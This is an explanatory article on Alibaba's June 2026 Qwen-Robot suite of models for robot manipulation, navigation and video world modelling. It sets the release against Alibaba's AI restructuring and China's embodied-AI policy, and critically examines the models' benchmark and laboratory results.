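# Qwen-Robot in Alibaba's AI investment and China's embodied-AI policy

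## Embodied AI and the parts of Alibaba involved

Qwen-Robot is a suite of three AI models for robots. Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released it on 16 June 2026 as part of its Qwen (千问) family of AI models. One model controls arms and grippers, another handles navigation, and the third predicts how a scene will change after an action. The launch came amid Alibaba's pledge to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure, and a national policy that since March 2025 has named embodied AI as an industry to cultivate.

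### Terms

Embodied AI, also called physical AI, perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, a drone or a car. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, give the example of mobile robots on a car assembly line that could build a sports car, then an SUV, then a light truck, and adjust when the line changes. They add that Chinese writers also use the term for virtual agents. A plan from Beijing's Haidian District, for instance, covers interaction with both virtual and physical environments, so a Chinese document on "embodied intelligence" (具身智能) may include software that runs only in a simulator.

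Agentic AI plans, calls software tools and carries out multi-step tasks with little human help. One example is Alibaba's shopping assistant, which takes a customer from a vague idea through to after-sales service. Hannas and colleagues class embodied AI as a type of agentic AI, though most people use "agentic" to mean programs that work on a screen.

The Qwen team built its robot navigation model on Qwen-VL, Alibaba's foundation model for images and text. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

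A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Given a view of a table and the words "put the cup on the plate", it outputs one small arm movement after another until the cup is on the plate. Google's RT-2 was an early example.

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, in Alibaba's case by generating video. Given a picture of a glass at the edge of a table and a command to push it, the model should produce video of the glass falling.

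An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its own joints, reach and cameras. Examples include the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, and the Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research laboratories.

### Why a model that describes a picture cannot move an arm

A general model that accepts images can name everything on a kitchen counter and list the steps for making tea, but that isn't enough for a robot to make the tea. Hao, Tang and Zheng (2026) explain why in *具身智能的关键挑战和技术* ("Key challenges and technologies of embodied intelligence"), a review in the bulletin of China's natural science foundation. General models are weak on space, time and action in physical scenes because their training data differ so much from what a robot encounters. Their output is also too coarse. A model can produce the instruction "pick up the cup", but the motors in a robot's arm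 need positions, angles and forces, updated many times a second. To get a model to produce these, developers have to train it further on recordings of robots at work.

Such recordings are scarce. Developers of language models can collect text and pictures in bulk from the internet, but it holds no comparable stock of joint positions and grip forces. People have to record these, usually by steering a real robot through a task by remote control or by wearing motion-capture equipment, and repeat the task until there are enough good demonstrations. Google's collection for RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2, came to 130,000 demonstrations on 13 robots. Open X-Embodiment, which pooled 60 sources and 22 hardware platforms, reached a little over a million trajectories, each the record of one attempt at a task. The DROID dataset has 76,000 trajectories, totaling only 350 hours. Robots also need examples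 of planning and spatial reasoning, for which Hao and colleagues put the gap between robotics and general-purpose models at two to three orders of magnitude.

Simulators are a cheaper source of training data, since a program can generate attempts around the clock without wearing out a robot's gearbox. But a model that works in simulation may fail in a real room because of a small difference in friction, lighting or the weight of an object. Researchers try to prevent this by randomly varying these properties during training, or by measuring the real setting and matching the simulator to it.

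Existing robot data are hard to pool because each robot body records movement differently. An arm with six joints produces six angles at each instant, while one with seven produces seven, and the third number may describe an elbow on one machine and something else on another. Cameras also sit in different places, so the same reach for the same cup gives different pictures. Hao and colleagues report that laboratories' hardware follows no common standard, so data from one machine are of little use to another, and that the field still lacks a general way to represent action.

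As a result, a model's performance often drops sharply when the robot or the setting changes, according to 李's report on the launch for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *阿里发布具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列，三大模型让机器人学会“边走、边看、边思考*. In a severe case described by Hao and colleagues, OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters, had overfitted to particular scenes, and its success rate was close to zero when testers put it in kitchens or gave it objects unlike those in its training data.

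When developers retrain a model to control a machine, it can lose some of its ability to interpret flat pictures. Large models are also too slow for precise control, which calls for more than 100 decisions a second. Hao and colleagues found that the mainstream VLAs make between 3 and 15. RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, makes about three.

One answer to the speed problem is to divide the work between two models, which Chinese engineers call the "brain" (大脑) and the "cerebellum" (小脑). The brain, which is large and slow, breaks an instruction into steps, and the cerebellum turns each step into motion. Helix, from the American robot maker Figure, pairs a slow model of seven billion parameters with a fast one of 80 million and reaches 200 decisions a second. Synchronizing the two models is a new engineering problem, and some developers prefer a single network that turns camera images directly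 into motor commands. A single network is simpler to build, but it depends more on good data and handles long tasks less well. Government plans also use the terms "brain" and "cerebellum", and Beijing's action plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for work on both.

### Bodies, models and cloud

The industry divides roughly along the same lines as the technical problem. Some companies, such as Unitree, make robot bodies, including the motors, joints, sensors, batteries and frame. Others make the models that control those bodies, such as Qwen-Robot. Cloud computing companies support both by renting out data centres. Training a large model takes far more computing power than a robot can carry, and the trained model may also run in a data centre and connect to the robot over a network. Fast motor control generally has to stay on board, because a robot that is about to drop something can't wait for a distant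 server to respond.

A customer can sometimes buy the layers separately. The Shenzhen company Digit (数字华夏) makes the Xialan S02, a humanoid robot for malls and convention centres. It has no fixed language model, and Hannas and colleagues note that users choose the provider, but it uses Digit's own model to recognise emotions. Many firms work in more than one layer in this way, and a robot maker that buys computing from a cloud company may also compete with that company in models.

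Companies at each layer also earn money differently. A body maker sells machines, while a model developer may charge for use or give the model away, as Alibaba did in August 2026 when it published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its flagship Qwen3.8-Max. A cloud company can profit from a free model if the people who adopt it then rent computers to train and run it. Robotics firms are already among Alibaba's cloud customers. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), a Tencent News report on Alibaba's latest results, lists embodied AI beside the internet, car, finance and biotechnology industries as a source of growth in the company's AI-related cloud products. Those products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2026, but that figure covers every industry, so it doesn't show how much robot makers spend.

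### Alibaba and its units

Alibaba was founded in 1999, is based in Hangzhou and is listed in New York and Hong Kong. Most of its revenue comes from online shopping, chiefly through Taobao and Tmall. Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), one of its founders, has been chief executive since 2023. In Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), Wu and the chairman, Joe Tsai, present the company as a supplier of every layer of AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Robots hardly figure in this account, and the letter to shareholders is about software agents and office work.

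Alibaba Cloud rents out computing. According to the annual report, the research firm Gartner ranked Alibaba fourth in the world in 2025 for rented computing infrastructure, and IDC ranked it first in China for public cloud services. Since the June quarter of 2026, the company has reported the cloud business together with its chip designer, T-Head, as AI Cloud and Compute Services. That segment had revenue of 61.0 billion yuan in the September quarter, compared with 271.5 billion for the whole group.

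The models come from a laboratory that has changed its name and its place within Alibaba more than once in 2026. It began the year as Tongyi Lab, the home of the Qwen models. On 16 March, Wu put it into a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, named after the small units of text or image that AI models process and that providers bill for. Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026) lists the other members as Qwen, Wukong, AI Innovation and a line that sells access to models. Qwen here means the unit behind the consumer app, and Wukong is a platform of AI agents for companies. In an internal memo on 8 April, Wu raised Tongyi Lab to a business unit under its chief, Zhou Jingren, and set up a technology committee for the group. CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) adds that Alibaba Cloud got a new chief technology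 officer, Li Feifei, a database specialist who is not the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li known for work on world models.

Two months later, on 8 June, Alibaba merged the unit with Future Life Lab, a research team from the Taobao and Tmall business, to form Token Foundry, according to *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit* (Dou, 2026). Wu runs Token Foundry directly. *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Zhou became Alibaba's chief scientist, with the task of founding a new institute for long-range AI research. Qwen-Robot appeared eight days after the merger, so most of the work on it must have been done under the older names. Many articles still call the same researchers "Tongyi Lab" or "the Qwen team". Two employees told The Information that Dayiheng Liu has since become head of the team's language-model side (*Alibaba Appoints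 New Head of Qwen LLM Team*).

The accounts use another set of labels. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), published on 20 August, combines the company's "AI model labs" with the Qwen app and QwenWork, an AI agent for offices, in a segment called AI Labs and Applications. Token Foundry is presumably part of the AI model labs. The segment is small compared with the cloud business. In the September quarter it had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion yuan on Alibaba's adjusted measure of operating profit.

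Three other organisations have robotics work of their own. DAMO Academy, a research institute that Alibaba founded in 2017, was not among the five units that went into Token Hub, and Alibaba's description of its segments does not mention it by name. Amap is a mapping and navigation service, known in Chinese as Gaode (高德). Alibaba counts it under "All others", together with a health company, a film and entertainment group and a games studio, so anything Amap spends on robots is not included in the figures for the AI labs.

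Ant Group, which operates the payment service Alipay, is an affiliate of Alibaba. Alibaba took a 33% stake in 2019 but does not control it. Ant's robots are therefore Ant's own projects, and their costs are not reported in Alibaba's segments, even when a headline groups the two companies under one name.

### Timeline

- 24 February 2025: Alibaba pledges more than 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud infrastructure.
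- 5 March 2025: Premier Li Qiang includes embodied intelligence in the Government Work Report for the first time, as Hannas and colleagues record.
- 23 October 2025: The Communist Party's Central Committee names it among the technologies for faster development.
- 16 March 2026: Alibaba gathers five AI units into Alibaba Token Hub, under Wu.
- 8 June 2026: Alibaba forms Token Foundry from the Tongyi model unit and Future Life Lab.
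- 16 June 2026: Alibaba releases Qwen-Robot.
- 20 August 2026: Alibaba reports results under its new segments for the first time.
- 19 November 2026: Wu tells investors that Alibaba may lower its long-term targets for computing capacity, 饶 reports.

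## What Alibaba released in June 2026 and how it works

The Qwen team's slogan for the launch was "Seeing is not acting," Jungco (2026) reports in *Alibaba Unveils Qwen's First Suite of AI Models for Robots*. In a post on X, which the website traeai reproduces, the team called the suite "a full stack for embodied intelligence" and presented its parts as tools that developers can combine. The three models are less unified than "stack" suggests, since each starts from a different generation of Qwen and has its own technical report.

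| Model | Built on | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | Qwen3.5-4B | Camera images, an instruction, the robot's joint positions, its recent movements | A short run of arm and gripper movements |
| Qwen-RobotNav | Qwen3-VL, at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters | Images from one or more cameras, an instruction, a task mode | Eight points to move through |
| Qwen-RobotWorld | Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and a video generator (20 billion) | An opening image and an instruction | Video of what happens next |

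A developer who wanted all three would need to run three separate models. The long tasks Alibaba demonstrated also need a fourth, a general Qwen model, to plan them.

### Qwen-RobotManip

Qwen-RobotManip, the model for arms and grippers, has two parts. The larger is Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters and interprets the camera images and the written instruction together. The smaller, which the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) calls the action expert, turns the result into movement. Five of its ten layers draw on the images and the other five on the instruction.

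The action expert begins with random numbers and corrects them in four steps, a method known as flow matching. During training, the Qwen team took a recorded movement *a* and blended it with random noise *ε*:

x(t) = (1 − t)·ε + t·a

At t = 0 this is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network learned to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. A working robot has no recorded movement to aim for, so the network starts from noise and takes four steps, estimating the direction again before each one and moving a quarter of the full distance. Suppose one of the numbers should be 10 and the noise is 2. The right direction is 8, so each step adds 2, giving 4, 6, 8 and 10. Real estimates are less exact and change from step to step. Starting from noise is useful because there are often several good ways to reach for a cup, and different noise can lead to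 different ones. If the network instead averaged a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right, the robot would hit the obstacle.

To combine recordings from different robot bodies, the team drew up a form with 80 fixed slots that every robot fills in as far as it can. Each of two arms has 29 slots:

- 7 for the joints of the arm
- 9 for the position and orientation of the gripper or hand
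- 1 for how far the gripper is open
- 12 for the finger joints, if the robot has fingers

The other 22 slots are spare and can hold values such as the speed of a wheeled base. A Franka Panda, with one seven-joint arm and a simple gripper, fills 17 slots and leaves 63 at zero. A two-armed robot uses both blocks.

The team excluded empty slots from the training error so that the network would not waste training on predicting those zeros. They also averaged the error over the filled slots, so a recording from a simple arm counts as much as one from a two-handed robot.

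A common form doesn't help if the same movement produces different numbers on different robots. Robot makers usually measure position from the base of the arm. If two arms are mounted at right angles to each other beside the same table, pushing a cup away from the camera may be a forward movement for one and a sideways movement for the other. RobotManip instead records how far the gripper moves and turns relative to the camera, so movements that look alike in the picture have similar numbers, whichever robot makes them.

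The conversion uses the rotation R that takes the gripper's own axes to the camera's. If the gripper moves by t and turns by Q, both measured in its own axes, the model records a displacement of R·t and a rotation of R·Q·R⁻¹. A more compact formula handles both at once, but it makes a gripper that only turns on the spot appear to travel as well, by an amount that depends on its distance from the camera. The Qwen team rejected that formula because errors in measuring the camera's position would affect its results more.

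The chosen method still relies on measurements of where each camera sits relative to the robot and how its lens projects the scene. Where these are missing, the model can use movements relative to the robot's base instead, but those movements are not expressed in the common frame.

RobotManip also receives a record of what the robot has just done, made up of earlier images, joint positions and movements. Two arms of the same model can differ in speed or stiffness, and the record lets the network adjust without retraining. In early training, the team always supplied the most recent movements, and the network learned to copy them, which gave a low training error but poor results on actual tasks. The team fixed this by supplying stretches from random points in the same recording instead.

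Alibaba trained RobotManip on about 38,100 hours of robot and human demonstrations, roughly two thirds of them synthetic. One in ten training examples came from ordinary image-and-text data, to keep the underlying Qwen model from losing its general abilities. The team then trained RobotManip again on demonstrations from each benchmark or robot it would be used with. A factory that adopted it would probably have to do the same, though perhaps with few examples, since the team used 130 demonstrations across five tasks in one experiment.

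During this second round of training, the model can stop following instructions. For example, if every training scene with a red bowl involves the same task, the model can learn to perform that task whenever a red bowl appears, whatever the instruction. The team found that mixing in some of the original training data helps.

The strongest evidence for the design comes from a test in which an ARX robot arm attempted four tasks that only another type of robot had demonstrated. Alibaba Cloud's own announcement, *Qwen-RobotManip*, reports a success rate of 55%, compared with 7.5% without the shared form and 12.5% without the camera-relative movements. Each version made 40 attempts, so the gap is too wide to be luck. The announcement also describes the robot trying again after an object slipped from its grip, which nobody had programmed it to do. But Alibaba Cloud says recovering from failure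 remains hard, as do long tasks and tasks that involve a lot of physical contact.

### Qwen-RobotNav

Qwen-RobotNav uses camera images and an instruction to predict where a robot should go next. It outputs eight waypoints, each with a forward position, a sideways position and a heading, and the robot's own controller turns these into steps or wheel movements. A few moments later, the model receives new images and predicts eight more waypoints.

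Zhang, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, trained it on five kinds of task: following directions, reaching a given point, finding an object, following a person and driving a car. (TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Qwen robot series with three foundation models for embodied AI* (2026) lists four, because it puts the second and third together.)

These tasks need different kinds of memory. A robot told to "go past the sofa and turn left at the second door" has to remember a sofa it passed a minute ago. One that is following a man in a blue shirt needs a sharp picture of where he is now, and old images only get in the way. No robot can keep everything, since four cameras soon produce more images than a language model can process. Earlier navigation models settled on one rule, such as keeping the latest frames or sampling evenly from the whole trip. RobotNav leaves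 the choice open, and whoever calls the model can set:

- the total number of tokens available for images, usually between 2,048 and 4,096
- how strongly to favour recent frames
- how much weight each camera gets
- whether to draw frames from the whole trip or only the latest part

Fewer tokens mean a smaller, blurrier image. The second setting, the decay γ, works through an exponential. If the model keeps T frames, numbered from 0 for the oldest to T − 1 for the newest, frame t has the weight

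w(t) = exp(γ · t / (T − 1))

The oldest frame always has a weight of 1. With γ = 2, the newest has a weight of e², so it gets about 7.4 times as many tokens as the oldest. With γ = 0, all frames would have equal weight.

For a robot with four cameras, 11 frames of history and a budget of 2,048 tokens, the 11 frame weights add up to about 36.2, so the oldest frame gets 57 tokens and the newest 418. The program then divides each frame's tokens among the cameras. With the example weights from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2 for the front, 1 for each side and 0.5 for the rear), the newest front image gets 186 tokens and the newest rear image 46. In practice, the gap between old and new frames is somewhat narrower, because the program first reserves a minimum for every image. With a minimum of four tokens, the newest frame would get 398 and the oldest 68.

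During training, the team changed these settings at random for every example so that the model would work with any combination. They did not alter Qwen3-VL's internal structure. Plain text between the images labels each one ("Time step 0", "Front View"), and an opening sentence specifies whether the model should act as a robot or a car. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that a new type of machine, such as a drone, would need only a new opening sentence.

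Training took little compute by the standards of large models. The eight-billion-parameter version needed 2,816 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would take about two weeks on a single server with eight of them.

RobotNav can work alone when the instruction describes a route. In an exhibition hall that was not in its training data, it guided a robot dog 21.78 metres from a mock living room to a mock medical room, using only written directions. Told to go back, the dog walked the whole route in reverse and ended near its starting point.

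### The green umbrella

A robot needs a planner to carry out a request that doesn't describe a route. In the release's main example, a user says they may have left a green umbrella at Cotti Coffee, a Chinese café chain, and asks the robot to check and to note anything interesting on the way.

The planner in Alibaba's system is Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model with no special training for robots. It uses RobotNav as a tool, as an office agent might use a search engine. Each call contains a short goal in plain language, one of four modes (follow directions, go to a point, find an object, track a target) and the memory settings. A small program between the two models, called the harness, passes the calls along and reports back.

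The planner began the errand by identifying the café as the destination from the request and using the first images to establish where the robot was. By its fourth turn, it had picked out landmarks and used a map to determine that the robot should go right. RobotNav then moved the robot by converting the current goal and the camera images into waypoints, and by the seventh turn the robot was crossing a corridor. At turn 21, the planner detected an Alibaba logo and used it to correct its estimate of the robot's position. It then searched for the café's exact location and sent the robot there. Once the robot arrived, the planner found a green umbrella in the camera images and reported to the user that the umbrella appeared to still be there.

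The planner decided what to look for, when to change direction and whether the job was finished, while RobotNav handled the movement between those decisions. For a search, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues recommend that the planner start with a large token budget and frames from the whole trip, so that the robot doesn't revisit places it has already checked. When the object comes into view, the planner should switch to recent frames for the approach.

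The harness also limits how many images the planner has to process. After each stretch of movement, it writes a short record of the goal, the places the robot searched, the things it passed and the outcome, with the numbers of a few key frames. If the robot is looking for a mug, the record might show that it isn't on the kitchen counter or dining table and that a shelf in the corridor is still worth checking. The planner reads these notes and retrieves the stored images only when the notes aren't enough. It can also run separate tools that detect objects or describe a scene.

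The umbrella test was a single errand that Alibaba chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often the system fails. A simulated benchmark, in which the system explores a building to answer questions about it, is more informative. The same two models answered 76.7% of those questions correctly. The umbrella test also only required the robot to look. Fetching the umbrella would have required RobotManip, and the demonstration didn't include an arm.

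Alibaba paired RobotManip with a different general model, Qwen-Omni, which handles speech and images. In a set of videos, Qwen-Omni monitors a table, generates tasks, speaks them aloud and assesses whether RobotManip has done them. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, *Was it expected that Qwen is working on this?*, sketched how navigation and handling might work together to clear a driveway of snow. The planner would pick a strip, RobotNav would drive the machine to it, RobotManip would work the plow, and the planner would then pick the next strip. This is still a thought experiment, though nothing in the design rules it out.

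### Qwen-RobotWorld

Qwen-RobotWorld, the suite's world model, generates video from an opening picture and a sentence such as "put the red cup on the shelf". *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this with the usual formula for a world model, s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), in which the next state of the scene depends on the present state, here an image, and an action, here a sentence.

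The system has three parts. Qwen2.5-VL, which the team left unchanged, converts the sentence into numbers. A much smaller network compresses video frames into a code and later expands them. Between these two is the generator, which has 60 layers and 20 billion parameters. It starts with noise in place of the future frames and gradually removes it, using the same flow-matching method that RobotManip applies to movements. The opening image stays free of noise throughout, so the video has to continue from it. The generator combines information from the sentence and the picture at every layer.

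The video generator reads sentences with a language model of seven billion parameters, which is larger than what most video generators use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that the larger model brings general knowledge, for instance that a robot's arm is rigid. Video generators often get this wrong, and a robot that learned from a video of an arm growing ten centimetres to reach a cup would learn something false about how arms move.

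The model expresses actions as sentences such as "turn left", which don't specify joint angles, so it can cover more than 20 types of body, including grippers, humanoids and cars. This approach also needs good captions, so the team had a model describe each training clip's goal, then the movements, then the visible effects, and use those descriptions to write one long caption and one short one. The collection has about 8.6 million captioned clips, 30% of them general video with no robots.

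RobotWorld can also turn video of a person into video of a robot. The developers supply the original video with the hands masked out, along with a plain simulation of a robot arm making the same movements. RobotWorld combines them into a realistic scene with the arm in place of the hands.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose three uses for RobotWorld: producing extra training videos, testing a control model virtually before it runs on a real robot, and helping a robot plan by showing it the result of an action in advance. They call these "promising application directions" and say each would need further adaptation. For example, RobotManip outputs gripper movements, but RobotWorld takes a sentence as input, so RobotManip can't be tested in RobotWorld without changes.

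The team tested the generated videos on four benchmarks, which scored such things as whether the arm followed the instruction and whether objects obeyed gravity. RobotWorld came first on two, one of which contains only 21 samples. The team didn't train a robot on the videos to see whether it improved, so the model's value to robot makers is still unproven. With 27 billion parameters in total, the model is also too large to run on board a robot, so developers need servers to use it.

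### Running the models at a distance

In Alibaba's tests, RobotManip wasn't on the robot either but ran on a remote server. The robot sent its camera images over WiFi, and each reply from the server contained a sequence of movements that took the arm a while to carry out. Sending movements in batches makes this setup workable for a machine that may need more than 100 motor commands a second.

To keep the delay from interrupting the arm's movement, the team used a technique called real-time chunking, in which the robot requests its next run of movements before it finishes the current one. If a run lasts one second and the server takes a fifth of a second to respond, the robot has to send its images at least a fifth of a second before the run ends so that the next one arrives in time.

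Because of the delay, the server still plans from slightly old images. This matters little for a bowl sitting on a table but much more for a ball rolling off it. If the WiFi drops out for longer than the current run lasts, the arm runs out of actions.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran the four-billion-parameter version of RobotNav on a server and on a Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots, carried by a Unitree Go2 robot dog. Each prediction took an average of 196 milliseconds on the server, including network time, and 204 on the onboard computer. Both allow about five predictions a second, so a robot moving at one metre per second travels about 20 centimetres between predictions. The server's times varied more, with occasional spikes, so the team considers the onboard computer better for following a person.

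The Hacker News commenter claimed that such models are still too big and expensive for the hardware that robots carry. RobotNav does run on a robot if the buyer pays for a powerful onboard computer and the developers compress the model first, as Alibaba's did. For RobotManip, Alibaba describes only running the model on a remote server. A customer who did the same would need a connection to a server whenever the robot was working, which would suit Alibaba because it rents out servers.

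### Weights, code and licences

The RobotManip and RobotNav reports each link to a GitHub repository, while the RobotWorld report links only to a blog post. The Hacker News commenter complained at the time of the launch that Alibaba had released neither the weights nor the training scripts, "so you can't actually use it." It is unclear whether the company has published the weights since then, and under what licence. It did publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August.

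Without the weights, an outside laboratory could try to rebuild RobotManip from its detailed report. The robot recordings and videos of people that Alibaba used are open to anyone, but the 28 million image-and-text examples it mixed in include proprietary data. The laboratory would also have to repeat the conversion of human videos into robot ones.

Alibaba told the *South China Morning Post* that selected corporate clients of Alibaba Cloud were also testing the models in pilot projects, according to Chen's *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models*. It is not known who these clients are, which robots they use or how the tests have gone. The pilots show that some cloud customers were interested by June, but not yet that the models are useful in a warehouse or a factory.

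### Before and after the suite

In late May 2026, the Qwen team had already published a report on Qwen-VLA, which also builds on Qwen3.5-4B. Alibaba's announcement, as carried in Mid-East.Info's *Entering the Physical AI Era*, therefore isn't quite right to present the three models as the company's first Qwen-based foundation models for robots. According to *Qwen Announces VLA Model That Controls Robots Across Different Hardware* (2026), Qwen-VLA handles manipulation and navigation in a single model and switches between robot bodies when the user changes the text instruction. Like the three models, it came with a report and a GitHub repository but no weights.

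Less than three weeks later, the same team was offering separate models for manipulation and navigation. The designs suggest that this is because the two jobs have different requirements. RobotManip needs precise information about joints and cameras to place a gripper, while RobotNav needs a long, adjustable visual memory and outputs only 24 numbers. The drawback is that a robot that has to walk to a shelf and take something from it depends on a planner to switch between the models.

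Alibaba doesn't appear to have issued a second version of any of the three by early December 2026. The closest thing to a successor is *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), an autonomous-driving model that followed in September. Alibaba promised to publish its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Driving was one of RobotNav's five tasks in June, so here too the Qwen team has moved from a shared model to a specialised one.

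## What the tests show

In June 2026, Qwen-RobotManip ranked first in one category of RoboChallenge, a benchmark that runs submitted models on real robots. Almost all of its lead came from one type of robot, and models had already scored higher outside that category. The rest of Alibaba's evidence comes from its own laboratory and from simulators. By autumn, other developers held the top places on two of the simulated benchmarks Alibaba had used.

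### How RoboChallenge works

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a fleet of ten robots that outside teams control over the internet. The first set of tasks, Table30 v1, has 30 jobs at or around a table, such as stacking bowls, folding a dishcloth and plugging in a network cable. The robots are of four types, none of them humanoid. The UR5, Franka Panda and ARX5 are single arms, and the ALOHA has two arms on a movable base.

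Each model attempts every task ten times, for 300 attempts in total. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the job. The process score also gives partial credit. In the drawer-opening task, a robot earns two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning its gripper towards the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for moving the arm back, and it loses half a point for each retry. RobotManip had a success rate of 0% and a process score of 47 on this task. A robot that always reached the handle but never opened the drawer would score at most 50, so RobotManip probably reached the handle most of the time and then failed to pull the drawer open.

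The benchmark has two tracks. On the specialist track, developers can train a separate model for each of the 30 tasks. On the generalist track, one model has to handle all the tasks for a given type of robot and use the instruction to tell them apart. There are four types of robot, so a generalist entry can still use four models. Alibaba entered the harder generalist track under the anonymous name Lira_generalist.

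### One robot accounts for the lead

RobotManip had a success rate of 45% and a process score of 59.83. The next model, DM0, had 37% and 48.43. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* gives results for every task, and each model attempted each task ten times, so readers can calculate the difference in successes between the two models on each robot.

| Robot | Tasks | RobotManip | DM0 | RobotManip's lead in successes |
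|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA (two arms) | 11 | 41.8% | 19.1% | 25 |
| ARX5 | 11 | 46.4% | 45.5% | 1 |
| UR5 | 6 | 51.7% | 58.3% | −4 |
| Franka Panda | 2 | 35.0% | 25.0% | 2 |
| All | 30 | 45% | 37% | 24 |

On the three single-armed robots together, DM0 led by 90 successes to 89, so the benchmark would have had no clear winner without the ALOHA.

The ALOHA result looks like a real strength. RobotManip put a pen into a pencil case nine times out of ten, against two for DM0, and was the only model on the generalist track to open a box of fries and pour them onto a plate, which it did three times. Its training data help to explain this. More than four fifths of the training hours show two-armed robots, in real and simulated recordings and in all the synthetic recordings that the Qwen team made from videos of people.

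RobotManip did badly on other tasks. It never opened the drawer, which DM0 opened nine times out of ten. Neither model could water a plant, sort three books onto a shelf or press three colored buttons in order. The buttons are hard because the scene can look the same before and after a press, so the robot has to remember which ones it has already pressed. Yakefu and colleagues found that the models they tested in 2025 averaged 5% on tasks of this kind.

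Alibaba's report also compares RobotManip with π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence. π0.5 had a success rate of 17.67% on the generalist track, but this was a weak version that college volunteers had trained on about 50 demonstrations per task, although the benchmark supplies up to 1,000. When the organizers trained π0.5 separately for each task with all the demonstrations, it reached 42.67%.

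This specialist version of π0.5 had a process score of 61.84, slightly higher than RobotManip's. By January 2026, Spirit v1.5, from the Chinese startup Spirit AI, had done better still, with a success rate of 50.33% and a process score of 66.09 (China Daily, 2026). It probably used a separate model for each task, as the best π0.5 entry did, so its results aren't directly comparable with RobotManip's. But in the abstract of its report, Alibaba says that RobotManip "ranks 1st in RoboChallenge" without naming the track, and a reader could easily think it leads the whole benchmark.

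Which track matters more depends on the buyer. A factory that needs a robot to do one job all day can train a model for that job and has little use for a generalist. A household robot would need to do dozens of jobs, and for that purpose RobotManip's performance, close to that of a set of 30 specialists, is impressive.

### Who runs the benchmark

Most of the people who built RoboChallenge work at Dexmal, a Chinese robotics startup, and the rest work at Hugging Face. Dexmal operates the robots and also developed DM0, the model that came second. Alibaba reportedly invested in Dexmal in late 2025. If so, Alibaba has a financial interest in the company that runs the benchmark and is Alibaba's closest competitor on it.

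These ties don't show that anyone altered a score, and the incentives conflict because Dexmal would have wanted its own model to win. Alibaba's anonymous entry would also have made favoritism harder, as long as the testers didn't know whose model it was.

Testers can affect the results because they place the objects before each attempt. Yakefu and colleagues compared several groups of testers and found that people who had built a model tended to learn where it worked best and place the objects there. They call this the "sweet-spot effect". To prevent it, RoboChallenge lays a reference photograph over the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. The organizers also publish video of every attempt.

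A bigger weakness is that entrants run their models on their own computers and send only movement commands to the robot. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge they can't check which model an entrant is using. A team could enter the generalist track with a separate model for each task, or even have a person steer the robot. Yakefu and colleagues ask entrants to release their models and code so that others can repeat the result, but nobody outside Alibaba can do that for RobotManip without its weights.

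### Alibaba's own robot trials

The Qwen team also tested RobotManip on robots in its own laboratory, where the gaps were much wider. It trained the model on 22.9 hours of demonstrations from a two-armed ALOHA robot and gave it seven tasks, with five attempts at each. RobotManip succeeded in 31 of the 35 attempts, or 88.6%, and π0.5 in 15, or 42.9%. The hardest task was inserting a disc into a slot, which RobotManip did twice and π0.5 never did.

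Four further tasks, with ten attempts each, had conditions absent from the demonstrations, such as clutter, unfamiliar objects and a flashing disco light. RobotManip succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts and π0.5 again in 15. Much of the difference came from a bowl-stacking task in which the instruction used left and right to specify which bowl went on top. RobotManip got this right in all ten attempts and π0.5 in one.

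Differences this large are unlikely to be luck, even with so few attempts. But Alibaba chose the tasks and trained both models, and a company usually knows how to get better results from its own model than from another company's. The setting also seems to matter a lot. In Alibaba's laboratory, RobotManip opened a drawer, put a block inside and closed the drawer in all five attempts, but on RoboChallenge it couldn't open a drawer at all. The robots and drawers were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a customer couldn't have predicted the RoboChallenge result from the laboratory one.

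With fewer demonstrations, the lead shrank. On an ARX robot with two arms, the team trained each model on 130 demonstrations covering five tasks, and gave it ten attempts at each:

| Task | Final step | RobotManip | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruits | Place the third fruit | 3 | 2 |
| Put blocks in a drawer | Close the drawer | 3 | 2 |
| Fold a towel | Make the second fold | 3 | 1 |
| Insert a screw | Insert the screw | 0 | 0 |
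| Unscrew a cap | Put it down | 3 | 1 |

RobotManip did as well or better every time, but it never reached the final step more than three times in ten. In the screw task, both models passed the screw from one hand to the other twice but never inserted it. A small manufacturer that could afford to record only 20 or 50 demonstrations of a job would probably see results closer to these than to the 88.6%.

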